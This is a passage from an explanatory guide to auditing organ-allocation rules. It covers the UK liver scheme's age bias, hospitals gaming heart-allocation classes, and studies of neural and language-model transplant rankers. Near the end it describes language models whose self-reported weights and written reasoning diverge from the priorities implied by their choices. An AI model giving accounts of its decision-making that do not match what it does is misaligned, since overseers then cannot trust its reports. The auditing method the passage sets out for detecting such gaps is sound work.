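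The developers could have noticed this before the launch. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe building the two survival models and then simulating allocation for a separate set of patients. They compared ranking by need alone, by survival after transplant alone, and by the combined score. Narayanan and colleagues argue that simulations run before the launch contained clear signs that the score would not meet its stated aims very well. Simulating a rule helps only if someone decides beforehand what would count as failure and breaks the results down by group.

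### The health service's reply

The gap in waiting times between younger patients and those over 60 grew from about 40 days before the scheme to 156 days under it, according to BBC News. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, replied that the service's duty was to "prevent patients from dying on the liver transplant waiting list".

This is a reasonable defence under one of the scheme's two official aims, fewer deaths on the waiting list. According to the modelling study, short-term deaths on the list fell under the scheme and death rates became equal across ages. Because waiting times became less equal, an auditor can't call the scheme fair or unfair to younger patients without knowing whether stakeholders wanted equal waiting times or equal death rates. But McGowan's reply doesn't answer the complaint about life-years, because preventing a death this year and adding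 the most years of life can require choosing different patients.

The patient charities that signed the joint response to the scheme's review accept that the scheme never aimed to equalise waiting times, but object that deaths alone are a poor measure of need. Some younger patients survive for years on the list but are too ill to work or sleep, and some reported suicidal thoughts. An audit that counts only deaths and transplants would record these patients as successes as long as they stayed alive.

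NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers the scheme's first seven and a half years. Depending on the year, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. These totals suggest that the scheme did better than the old system in some years and no better in others, though the period includes the pandemic. An age problem would not show up in these totals. The age mix of people receiving livers allocated by the scheme is more useful for that. It changed significantly, while the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, so a change in who needed a liver probably doesn't explain the shift.

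The review also shows that many allocation decisions are made outside the score. Hospitals still choose the recipients of livers from donors who die after their hearts stop, and these livers made up about a quarter of transplants. Of the 4,419 livers that went to the main scored pathway outside the first COVID-19 wave, hospitals transplanted 2,389 (54%) at the stage where the score determines the patient. An auditor who compared only match runs would therefore miss the decisions about where many of the livers went.

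The software can also differ from the published rule. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed which liver patients appeared on match runs, and the service took eight days to remove the error. Comparing the published formula with the endorsed weights would not have caught it. The auditor should keep a set of made-up patients with known scores and run them through the live system after every update.

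### When hospitals respond to the rule

A simulation of past patients assumes that hospitals will keep treating and listing patients as before. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that this is often false, because hospitals adapt to whatever earns priority. When the American network introduced its current heart policy in 2018, it placed patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that supports the heart, in the second most urgent of six classes and patients with a long-term implanted pump in the fourth. The share of transplant patients who had been on a balloon pump then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%.

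Given the timing, the policy probably caused much of this rise. It is harder to tell whether doctors were gaming the rule. Anagnostides and colleagues accept that some may have used the pumps to compensate for a crude classification that understated how ill their patients were. But the pumps can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs, so a rule that rewards their use may harm patients even when doctors mean well.

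Hospitals can still gain points for their patients under a composite score, even though it has no class boundaries to cross. Suppose X's hospital uses a device that raises X's urgency rating from 0.4 to 0.6, although X is no sicker. X gains 8 points under the endorsed weights and overtakes W by 56 to 55. The wrong patient then gets the organ, even though the rule's weights exactly match the endorsed ones.

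Hospitals may also change who is on the list. Anagnostides and colleagues found that about 20% of American heart candidates left the list between 2010 and 2024 for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals removed more than a third of these as too sick and recorded nearly a third as "other". Since regulators judge hospitals partly on waiting-list deaths, removing a dying patient improves a hospital's figures. The records don't show how often that was the motive, but an audit that counts only deaths on the list will miss these patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's review avoids this by counting removals for worsening illness together with deaths.

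Hospitals may also game their ratings by postponing risky heart transplants, though the evidence for this is weaker. Heart transplants and acceptance rates rise in May, just after a deadline for the data used in the ratings. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that hospitals wait for the new period because it gives them more time to recover from a bad result. The rise is statistically significant but small, and staffing or the supply of hearts may contribute to it.

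One recommendation is to base urgency on measurements that hospitals can't easily influence, and to audit cases at random, with penalties when a hospital can't justify using a device. A few audits may be enough if the penalty is large. Organ procurement organisations reacted quickly when federal officials began to examine out-of-sequence offers in 2025. The share of these offers fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

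Before a rule takes effect, the auditor can simulate some hospitals raising the ratings they are able to influence, and see which patients lose out. After it takes effect, the auditor can compare device use with patients' measurements, such as blood pressure. If device use rises while the measurements stay the same, hospitals are probably responding to the rule. The auditor therefore needs to repeat the audit after the rule has been in force for a while.

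### Asking stakeholders to judge the outputs

Stakeholders can also look at the allocations a rule produces and say whether they are fair. This is useful when nobody has endorsed any weights, or when people accepted the weights without realising their effects.

Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, using a model that predicts whether surgeons will accept a kidney for a particular patient. The model doesn't rank patients, so the study didn't test an allocation rule, but an auditor could use the same method on one.

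The researchers recruited 85 people online and analysed the answers of 75, after excluding eight with technical problems and two who failed attention checks. Each participant saw ten donors, each with ten possible recipients. A table gave the recipients' age, race, sex, distance and expected survival, along with the model's prediction and the surgeon's actual decision. Participants rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then between older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and others.

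The researchers then looked for the definition of fairness that best explained the ratings. They considered six, including these three:

- Accuracy equality means that the model is right equally often for both groups.
- Predictive equality means that, among patients whose surgeons declined the kidney, the model wrongly predicts acceptance equally often for both groups.
- Equal opportunity means that, among patients whose surgeons accepted, the model correctly predicts acceptance equally often for both groups.

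Accuracy equality received the most weight, at 45% for age, 48% for sex and 38% for race. Equal opportunity received less than 1% for all three, although the model did badly on it for age and sex. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that participants considered the model reasonably fair and cared most about accuracy equality.

The ratings may support the first conclusion, but the second is doubtful. If people gave high ratings for any reason, such as trust in a medical tool, the fitting method would favour whichever definitions made the model look fair, even if participants never thought about accuracy equality. The method also did not converge properly when started from equal weights instead of random ones, which suggests the exact percentages are fragile. Two of the six definitions are mirror images of each other as the paper states them, so ratings can't show which one people cared about.

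The examples also contained too little information about equal opportunity. A donor has at most two kidneys, so only one or two of the ten patients in each table could have received one. There was often only one accepted patient, so participants could not compare how the model treated accepted patients in two groups. High accuracy is easy to achieve in such a table, because a model that predicts refusal for everyone is right about at least eight of the ten patients.

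Treating surgeons' decisions as the correct answers can hide unfairness in those decisions. If surgeons unfairly refused kidneys for older patients, a model that copied them perfectly would be equally accurate for every age group.

The auditor could show stakeholders two ranked lists of the same patients, one from the endorsed score and one from the learned rule, without saying which is which. The lists should include cases where the rules disagree strongly, such as W and X, and come with a summary of how each group fares across many lists. Participants then say which list they would accept and why. A third, deliberately unfair list, with every hard-to-match patient at the bottom, tests whether participants notice this kind of unfairness. If most of them call that list fair too, the auditor can learn little from their approval of the others.

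A survey of 75 people can detect only large differences in opinion. If half of them prefer one list, the true share in a similar population could be anywhere from about 39% to 61%. The kidney study's participants were also younger and better educated than the American public. Because 65% were under 40, the sample is especially weak for judging whether a rule treats older patients fairly.

PSC Support reports that NHS Blood and Transplant held webinars in September 2025 to ask patients how satisfied they were with the draft recommendations for the liver scheme. Patients could say whether they liked the principles, but they would need to see ranked lists or simulated waiting times to know whether the new scheme put those principles into practice.

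### Correcting the rule

When a rule fails the audit, the first step is to find the cause of the mismatch. If the learned rule in the worked example fails only because its weights differ, the designer can replace them with 40, 30, 20 and 10 and run the audit again. Changing the weights is the wrong repair for a fault in a prediction, a rating scale or hospitals' behaviour. For instance, increasing the British score's weight on survival after a transplant would do little for younger patients while the five-year cap remains.

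Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the liver score's age bias. The health service could collect more and better data, which would allow predictions over a longer period but take time. It could instead keep the current predictions and require the ages of recipients to stay close to a distribution that society considers fair. This would work sooner, but someone would have to choose the distribution. The health service could also stop using age in the score, but they like this option least because removing a sensitive trait often fails to remove the bias and can make it worse. A model's prediction target often affects fairness more than the traits it uses.

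The official review's draft recommendations would change how age counts, measure need partly by quality of life, and introduce a simpler score that patients could calculate themselves, according to PSC Support. Patients could also appeal against their priority. Appeals would help with individual cases that no score handles well, but they favour patients who can argue their case, so the auditor should include successful appeals when comparing results by group.

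Every correction to the rule moves some patients down the list. Krishna Menon, the president of the British Transplantation Society, made this point to BBC News about the liver scheme. The scheme appears to have equalised death rates across ages, so giving younger patients more livers could raise deaths among older ones. The designer should simulate the corrected rule and check it against all the original limits, including those the old rule met.

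Corrections can also take years. PSC Support complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) says that in November 2025 staff were still examining the effects the review's recommendations would have. Until the changes are made, PSC Support wants hospitals to keep control of the livers that the score doesn't allocate, because doctors have used some of them to help patients the score disadvantages. A temporary measure like this is worth considering whenever a correction depends on new software.

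### Revisiting the endorsement or recording a departure

Sometimes the audit reveals a problem with the standard. Stakeholders may have endorsed two aims without noticing that they conflict, such as gaining life-years and preventing waiting-list deaths in the liver scheme, or accepted a rule whose effects they later find unacceptable. The standard then has to change, as it did for children waiting for hearts in Britain. The News International notes that Britain's old rule differed from those in other Western countries.

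An organisation may ask stakeholders to approve whatever its algorithm already does. To guard against this, it should present the endorsed and learned rules side by side without saying which is in use, and consult people who would lose under each. It should also explain what is new since the original decision. If the only new fact is that the learned rule differs from the old weights, there is no reason to expect stakeholders to change their minds.

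An organisation may also keep a mismatch for a good reason. Suppose tests for hard-to-match patients take so long that many organs would deteriorate before surgery. A committee might accept a weight of 3 instead of the endorsed 10 until faster tests arrive. It should publish both weights, the evidence for the delay, an estimate of how many hard-to-match patients will lose a transplant, and the name of the body that approved the change. The lower weight should also have an end date, as the 2026 lung reweighting did, and a condition that would end it sooner, such as most laboratories being able to return results within a set number of hours.

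The committee should not accept a weight just because the algorithm found it. If the algorithm gave hard-to-match patients 3 points because busy teams had passed them over for years, the low weight only repeats what those teams did. The committee would need separate evidence that the delay harms organs, and if it can't find any, it should restore the 10 points.

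## Auditing rules that have no written weights

The learned rule in the last worked example had four coefficients, so an auditor could compare them with the endorsed weights. A neural network may have thousands of parameters, none of which is the weight on urgency. A hospital that asks a language model to rank patients gets a list and perhaps an explanation, but no formula. In both cases the auditor has to infer the system's priorities from its choices.

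Probing and surrogate models can estimate the implicit weights of a rule that always ranks the same two patients in the same order. Neural policies and language models may not do so, because their priorities can change with the other patients on the list, the wording of a case or which patient appears first. The auditor therefore has to measure both the weights and how much they vary.

### A neural network for allocating hearts

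*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* describes a policy designed to maximise the total years of life gained from donated hearts. Like the British liver scheme, it starts from each patient's predicted survival gain. Always choosing the patient with the largest gain can fall short of this goal because it can waste later hearts.

Suppose a type O heart arrives. A patient with type AB blood would gain ten years from it, and a patient with type O blood would gain nine. The next heart is type A. It would also give the AB patient ten years, but the type O patient can't receive it. Giving the first heart to the AB patient leaves nobody to take the second, for a total of ten years. Giving it to the type O patient allows both transplants, for a total of 19 years.

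The policy deals with this by subtracting a number of years, called a potential, from each patient's predicted gain. If the potential is two years for the AB patient and zero for the type O patient, the type O patient comes first, with nine years to the AB patient's eight. To set the potentials, the researchers used hindsight to compute the best possible allocation of past hearts, then trained a neural network to choose the same patients from information available at the time. The network has 34 inputs, including the patient's region, the donor's blood type, and the mix of blood types and regions on the waiting list.

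The researchers simulated the policy and its rivals on American data from April to December 2019.

| Policy | Life-years gained per month |
|---|---|
| Current American policy | 1,422 |
| Weighted sum with optimised weights | 2,354 |
| Largest predicted gain first | 3,280 |
| Predicted gain minus fixed potentials | 3,297 |
| Predicted gain minus potentials from the neural network | 3,302 |
| Best possible with hindsight | 3,475 |

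The neural policy gained about 950 more life-years a month than the weighted sum, mostly because the weighted sum used attributes such as urgency and waiting time but not the predicted gain. Ranking patients by predicted gain alone closed 98% of the gap, and subtracting fixed potentials from the predicted gain closed more than 99%. A designer could publish the version with fixed potentials as a short formula. Replacing it with a network that nobody can read adds about five life-years a month, or 0.2%.

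Even the large gap is uncertain. The simulator measured life-years with the same predictions that the better policies used to choose patients, so errors in those predictions would not lower the policies' measured results. It also assumed that hospitals accept every offer.

Parts of the policy are easy to compare with endorsed weights. A patient who would live one year less without a transplant moves up as much as a patient who would live one year longer with one. Waiting time isn't among the network's inputs, so it can matter only through the survival predictions. Stakeholders who had endorsed 20 points for waiting time could object to that without looking inside the network.

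The potentials are harder to check. They are measured in years of life, so an auditor can read them as exchange rates. In the example, having type O blood instead of AB offsets two years of benefit. But unlike fixed potentials, the ones the network sets can depend on who else is waiting. If there were fewer type O patients on the list, the network might subtract only half a year from the AB patient, who would then come first by 9.5 to 9 although neither patient had changed.

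An auditor can place the same donor and two patients in several hundred past waiting lists and record the exchange rate each time. Suppose the rate ranges from half a year to two years, and stakeholders regard type O patients as hard to match. The endorsed score set the value of being hard to match at 6.7 years of benefit, with limits of about 5.3 and 8.3, so the network would fail on every list. If the rate were within the limits on some lists and outside them on others, stakeholders would first have to decide whether a patient's priority may depend on the rest of the list.

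### Language models choosing between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025, revised 2026) tested nine language models on 14 pairs of patients that people had already judged in research by McElfresh and colleagues. The patients differed in age, daily drinks and number of dependants. Nine pairs varied a single trait, and five set traits against each other. Each model judged each pair 60 times.

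Most models agreed with the majority of people when only age or only drinking differed, but there was more disagreement when the number of dependants differed. People favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models agreed with the majority when only dependants differed, but departed from it when age or drinking differed too.

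Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went to the less popular patient. For the eight models with published figures, the share was between 0.2% and 6.2%. The researchers see the models' lower share as a failure to reflect reasonable disagreement, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, while a model's figure shows how often one system changes its own answer. A published composite score would always give the same answer, which patients would consider a virtue. The researchers reply that a hospital would consult the same system repeatedly, so the minority's view would never prevail. That is true of any fixed rule, and it is a reason to examine whose weights the rule contains rather than to want random answers.

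The differences in weights are therefore more worrying than the consistency. The study also gave the models the eight patient profiles from the kidney exchange survey by Freedman and colleagues. All the models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two profiles, but many gave drinking more weight than age, whereas people did the opposite. DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient. A weighted sum can produce that result only if age has more than half the total weight, and its weight in the human answers was 42.6%. In harder pairs from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time.

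Some of these priorities changed when the researchers repeated the 14 pairs, first without letting the models see their earlier answers, then with the pairs in a new order, then with the two patients swapped. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred patient changed.

| Model | No memory of earlier pairs | Pairs in a new order | Patients swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36% | 14% | 36% |
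| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the changes occurred in pairs that differed in the number of dependants. In the test with eight profiles, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first with memory of earlier questions and age first without it. An auditor who tested only one of these setups would have reported a firm priority that the other reverses.

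One result looks like a testing error. It involves temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. For one pair of patients, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in every run at the standard temperature of 1, but the heavier drinker in every run at both 0 and 2. Four other models reversed in exactly the same way. Changing the amount of randomness shouldn't produce that pattern, so the most likely explanation is that the patients appeared in the opposite order in those runs. Auditors should store the full text of every question so that others can check for such errors.

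The researchers also tried to make models match people's judgments more closely by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Each of 132 people had judged 40 pairs. The researchers trained four small open models on 30 answers from each person (3,960 in all) and tested them on the other ten. Accuracy rose from between 54% and 58% to between 69% and 77%. When people could also flip a coin, it rose from between 41% and 46% to between 56% and 66%. The models learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on cases where the person had made a choice.

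A decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78%, slightly better than the best fine-tuned language model. For patients described by three numbers, a hospital would gain nothing by using the language model and would lose a rule that people can read. Fine-tuning also reproduces the answers of 132 survey participants, who never endorsed the resulting rule.

Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reported in September that chatbots make less nuanced transplant choices than "human doctors". Its findings match those of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, which Penn State University had publicised five days earlier. According to the university, the people in the comparison had no specified medical training. The study therefore can't show whether chatbots disagree with doctors.

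### Newer models and patients' responsibility

Newer models have replaced all nine in that study. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 later models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Laboratories have since released stronger models, so these results also describe only the versions tested.

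In each case, one patient had no history of harmful behaviour, and the other had drunk heavily, taken drugs or smoked but had since stopped. The models could give the kidney to either patient or decide at random. Among people, 67.6% gave it to the patient with no such history. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%, and most models nearly always chose to decide at random.

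This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the random option made no difference, and they attribute the change to the cases. Here the two patients differed only in behaviour that the models did not count, whereas the earlier pairs differed in traits such as age. The newer models may also have different priorities. Running both generations of models on both sets of cases would separate these explanations.

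The models rated the patients about as responsible for their behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42. But the models rated deciding on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. Whether this is a fault depends on the endorsed standard. Under the English health service's rule against unjustified lifestyle penalties, the models that chose at random would do better than the public, while Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient with no harmful history, would do worse.

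Context changed some models' choices a lot. Without extended reasoning, models favoured the patient with no harmful history 37.4% of the time when the other patient had known the risks, but only 12.6% when that patient had no access to the information. People's choices changed much less. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but chose the non-smoker in 85% of hip replacement cases. In those cases smoking made recovery harder but had not caused the illness, so the difference may be medically sensible. Even so, auditors can't approve a model for hip replacement decisions after checking only its kidney decisions.

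Broad ethical labels can hide such differences. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that 11 models favoured justice over three other principles of medical ethics, with win rates of 57% to 70%. But the models mostly applied justice as equal distribution, not as priority for those in greater need. Stakeholders who gave urgency the largest weight would want to know which meaning a model applies.

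### Choosing one patient or ranking them all

A model may behave differently in a full match run than it does on pairs. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used American records of 20 donated kidneys, with 15 real candidates for each. They asked three models either to pick the best candidate or to rank all 15. For each kidney, they shuffled the candidates three times and ran each order five times. They scored the full rankings with the Borda rule, from 14 points for first place to none for last.

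Leaving out blood type, height and weight had opposite effects in the researchers' two tasks. Without this information, Gemini 2.0 Pro picked Black candidates as the best less often, but moved more of them towards the top in the full rankings. An auditor should therefore test the model on the task the hospital will use it for.

Borda scores use the whole list, but their averages can mislead. Suppose two candidates from one group come 1st and 15th, and two from another come 7th and 9th. Both groups average seven points, but only the first has a candidate likely to get the kidney. The auditor should report how often each group reaches the top few places alongside its average score.

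Murray and colleagues compared each group's share of top places with its share of the candidates. A gap between the two may come from a legitimate factor, such as a longer wait, so it is better to compare the model's ranking with the one the endorsed score gives the same 15 people. The number of lists also matters, because repeating a list tests the model's consistency but adds no new patients. The 300 runs in each version of a task involved only 20 kidneys.

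The study also checked the models' basic medical competence. Without instructions, they correctly judged whether a kidney suited a candidate's blood type, height and weight only 69% to 78% of the time. All three models are now old, but the check is still worth copying, because a model that misreads blood types can appear to have strange values when it is actually making a factual error.

### Past decisions and endorsed values

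Developers often report how well a model's outputs match doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from the Toronto hospital network UHN, describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that simulated a committee deciding who should join the liver waiting list. The researchers gave language model agents the roles of a liver specialist, a surgeon, a cardiologist, a social worker and others. They tested the agents on data from about 8,400 candidates and on simulated patients whose conditions ruled out a transplant.

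The system correctly identified patients who should not have a transplant 98% of the time. It predicted survival benefit with 92% accuracy at six months and 95% at one year. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because most liver recipients survive the first year, so a system that approved every recipient would also be right most of the time. They also measure only factual predictions, and the study did not test whether the agents weigh urgency against benefit as stakeholders would want. It covered decisions about who joins the waiting list and did not examine how patients on the list are ranked.

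A model that matches past decisions can also copy their faults. In *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues studied real decisions about who could join a liver transplant waiting list. Each psychosocial or social factor they examined was associated with a 5 to 14 percentage point lower chance of being listed. Such factors accounted for 42.6% of the racial disparity affecting Asian patients, more than measures of liver health did. Some of them, such as having nobody to provide care after surgery, may affect survival, so this disparity may not be entirely unfair.

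*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* reports a survey in which respondents were split on whether developers should train AI on previous decisions or program it with specific objectives. Respondents accepted factors including urgency, life-years gained and past alcohol use as relevant, while most rejected gender, social disadvantage and crime. These answers suggest which traits to test but don't provide weights for them.

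One agreement figure isn't enough to show how closely a model follows the endorsed score. Suppose past decisions agree with the endorsed score on 80 of 100 pairs of patients, and a model agrees with past decisions on 90. The model could agree with the endorsed score on as many as 90 pairs or as few as 70. It agrees on 90 if the ten pairs where it differs from past decisions are all among the 20 where past decisions differ from the endorsed score. It agrees on 70 if those ten are all among the other 80. The auditor should therefore report the model's results separately for the 20 pairs where past decisions and the endorsed score differ.

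### A test protocol

Before testing, the auditor records the exact model version, instructions, temperature and memory setting that the hospital will use, along with the endorsed standard and tolerance. The test cases should include close calls, clear calls and pairs that the endorsed score and likely alternatives would rank differently, as with W and X.

| Test | What the auditor does | Sign of trouble |
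|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs each case many times in fresh sessions | The answer changes even when endorsed scores are far apart |
| Swapped order | Runs each pair both ways round and shuffles longer lists | One position keeps winning |
| Reworded cases | Rewrites the description without changing any facts | Answers change more than they do on identical repeats |
| One-trait changes | Changes one trait in small steps, including traits that must not count | An exchange rate is outside the limits, or a banned trait alters the order |
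| Changed list | Keeps two patients and replaces the others | The two patients change places |
| Stated reasons | Asks for reasons, then changes the trait that the model cited | The choice stays the same |

Repeating a case more times lets the auditor rule out smaller rates of inconsistency. A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten could still give the other answer up to about a quarter of the time. Sixty identical answers lower that limit to about 5%. An auditor can run every case ten times and the most important cases sixty times.

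Swapping the order of the patients lets the auditor separate a preference between them from a tendency to pick whoever is listed first. Suppose a model chooses P over Q in 90% of runs when P comes first and 60% when P comes second. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing P divided by the chance of choosing Q, are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, is the preference for P, equivalent to choosing P 79% of the time with no position effect. Half their difference, 0.90, is the effect of coming first. With figures of 70% and 30%, the preference would be zero.

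*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for testing whether rewording a case changes a model's answer. The study used 50 general clinical dilemmas, 12 models and 25 doctors. In tests on three of the models, repeating a case unchanged altered the answer 3% of the time. Paraphrasing it, even heavily, altered fewer than 9% of answers, while reversing the ethical considerations altered 23%. The models therefore responded more to content than to wording, though most answers stayed the same even after the reversal. Without the unchanged repeats, an auditor would have attributed some of the models' ordinary variation to the paraphrasing.

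The auditor can then estimate weights by fitting a logit model to the choices, with an extra term for position. A bootstrap should keep all the runs of a case together. Fitting the logit model separately to each wording and each type of list shows whether the weights stay the same. If an exchange rate is 0.9 times the endorsed one under one wording and 1.6 times under another, the average of 1.25 just passes the limit in the earlier example, but the audited model should still fail because patients would get different priority depending on who wrote their notes.

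How the auditor describes values also affects the estimates. Chandak and colleagues labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. When other doctors relabelled the options, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by using measurable traits, such as years of life gained.

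Finally, the auditor compares the weights estimated from the model's choices with the weights the model reports. Suppose a model, asked in a separate session to divide 100 points, gives 40 to urgency, 30 to expected benefit, 20 to waiting time and 10 to being hard to match. These match the endorsed weights, but the model's choices imply 33, 50, 13 and 3, so it fails the audit. The audit should be based on the choices because they determine who gets the organ.

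A model's explanations can sound more balanced than its decisions are. In the clinical dilemmas, the models' written answers mentioned on average 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides equally, yet most models gave almost the same recommendation every time. In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, the written reasoning matched the choices better. When models rated a patient highly responsible but chose at random, most of the reasoning acknowledged the responsibility but rejected it as an unfair basis for choosing. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but it can match a choice without having produced it. If a model's explanation cites P's long wait, the auditor can shorten that wait and see whether Q now comes first.

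If a model fails the audit because its weights shift, stakeholders have no fixed set of weights to endorse. Fine-tuning might steady the weights, but the hospital would have to repeat the whole audit afterwards, as it would after any update from the supplier. A simpler remedy is to have the language model extract facts from medical records and use a published score to rank patients. Staff can check an extracted waiting time or blood type against the record, and patients can see the weights in the published score.
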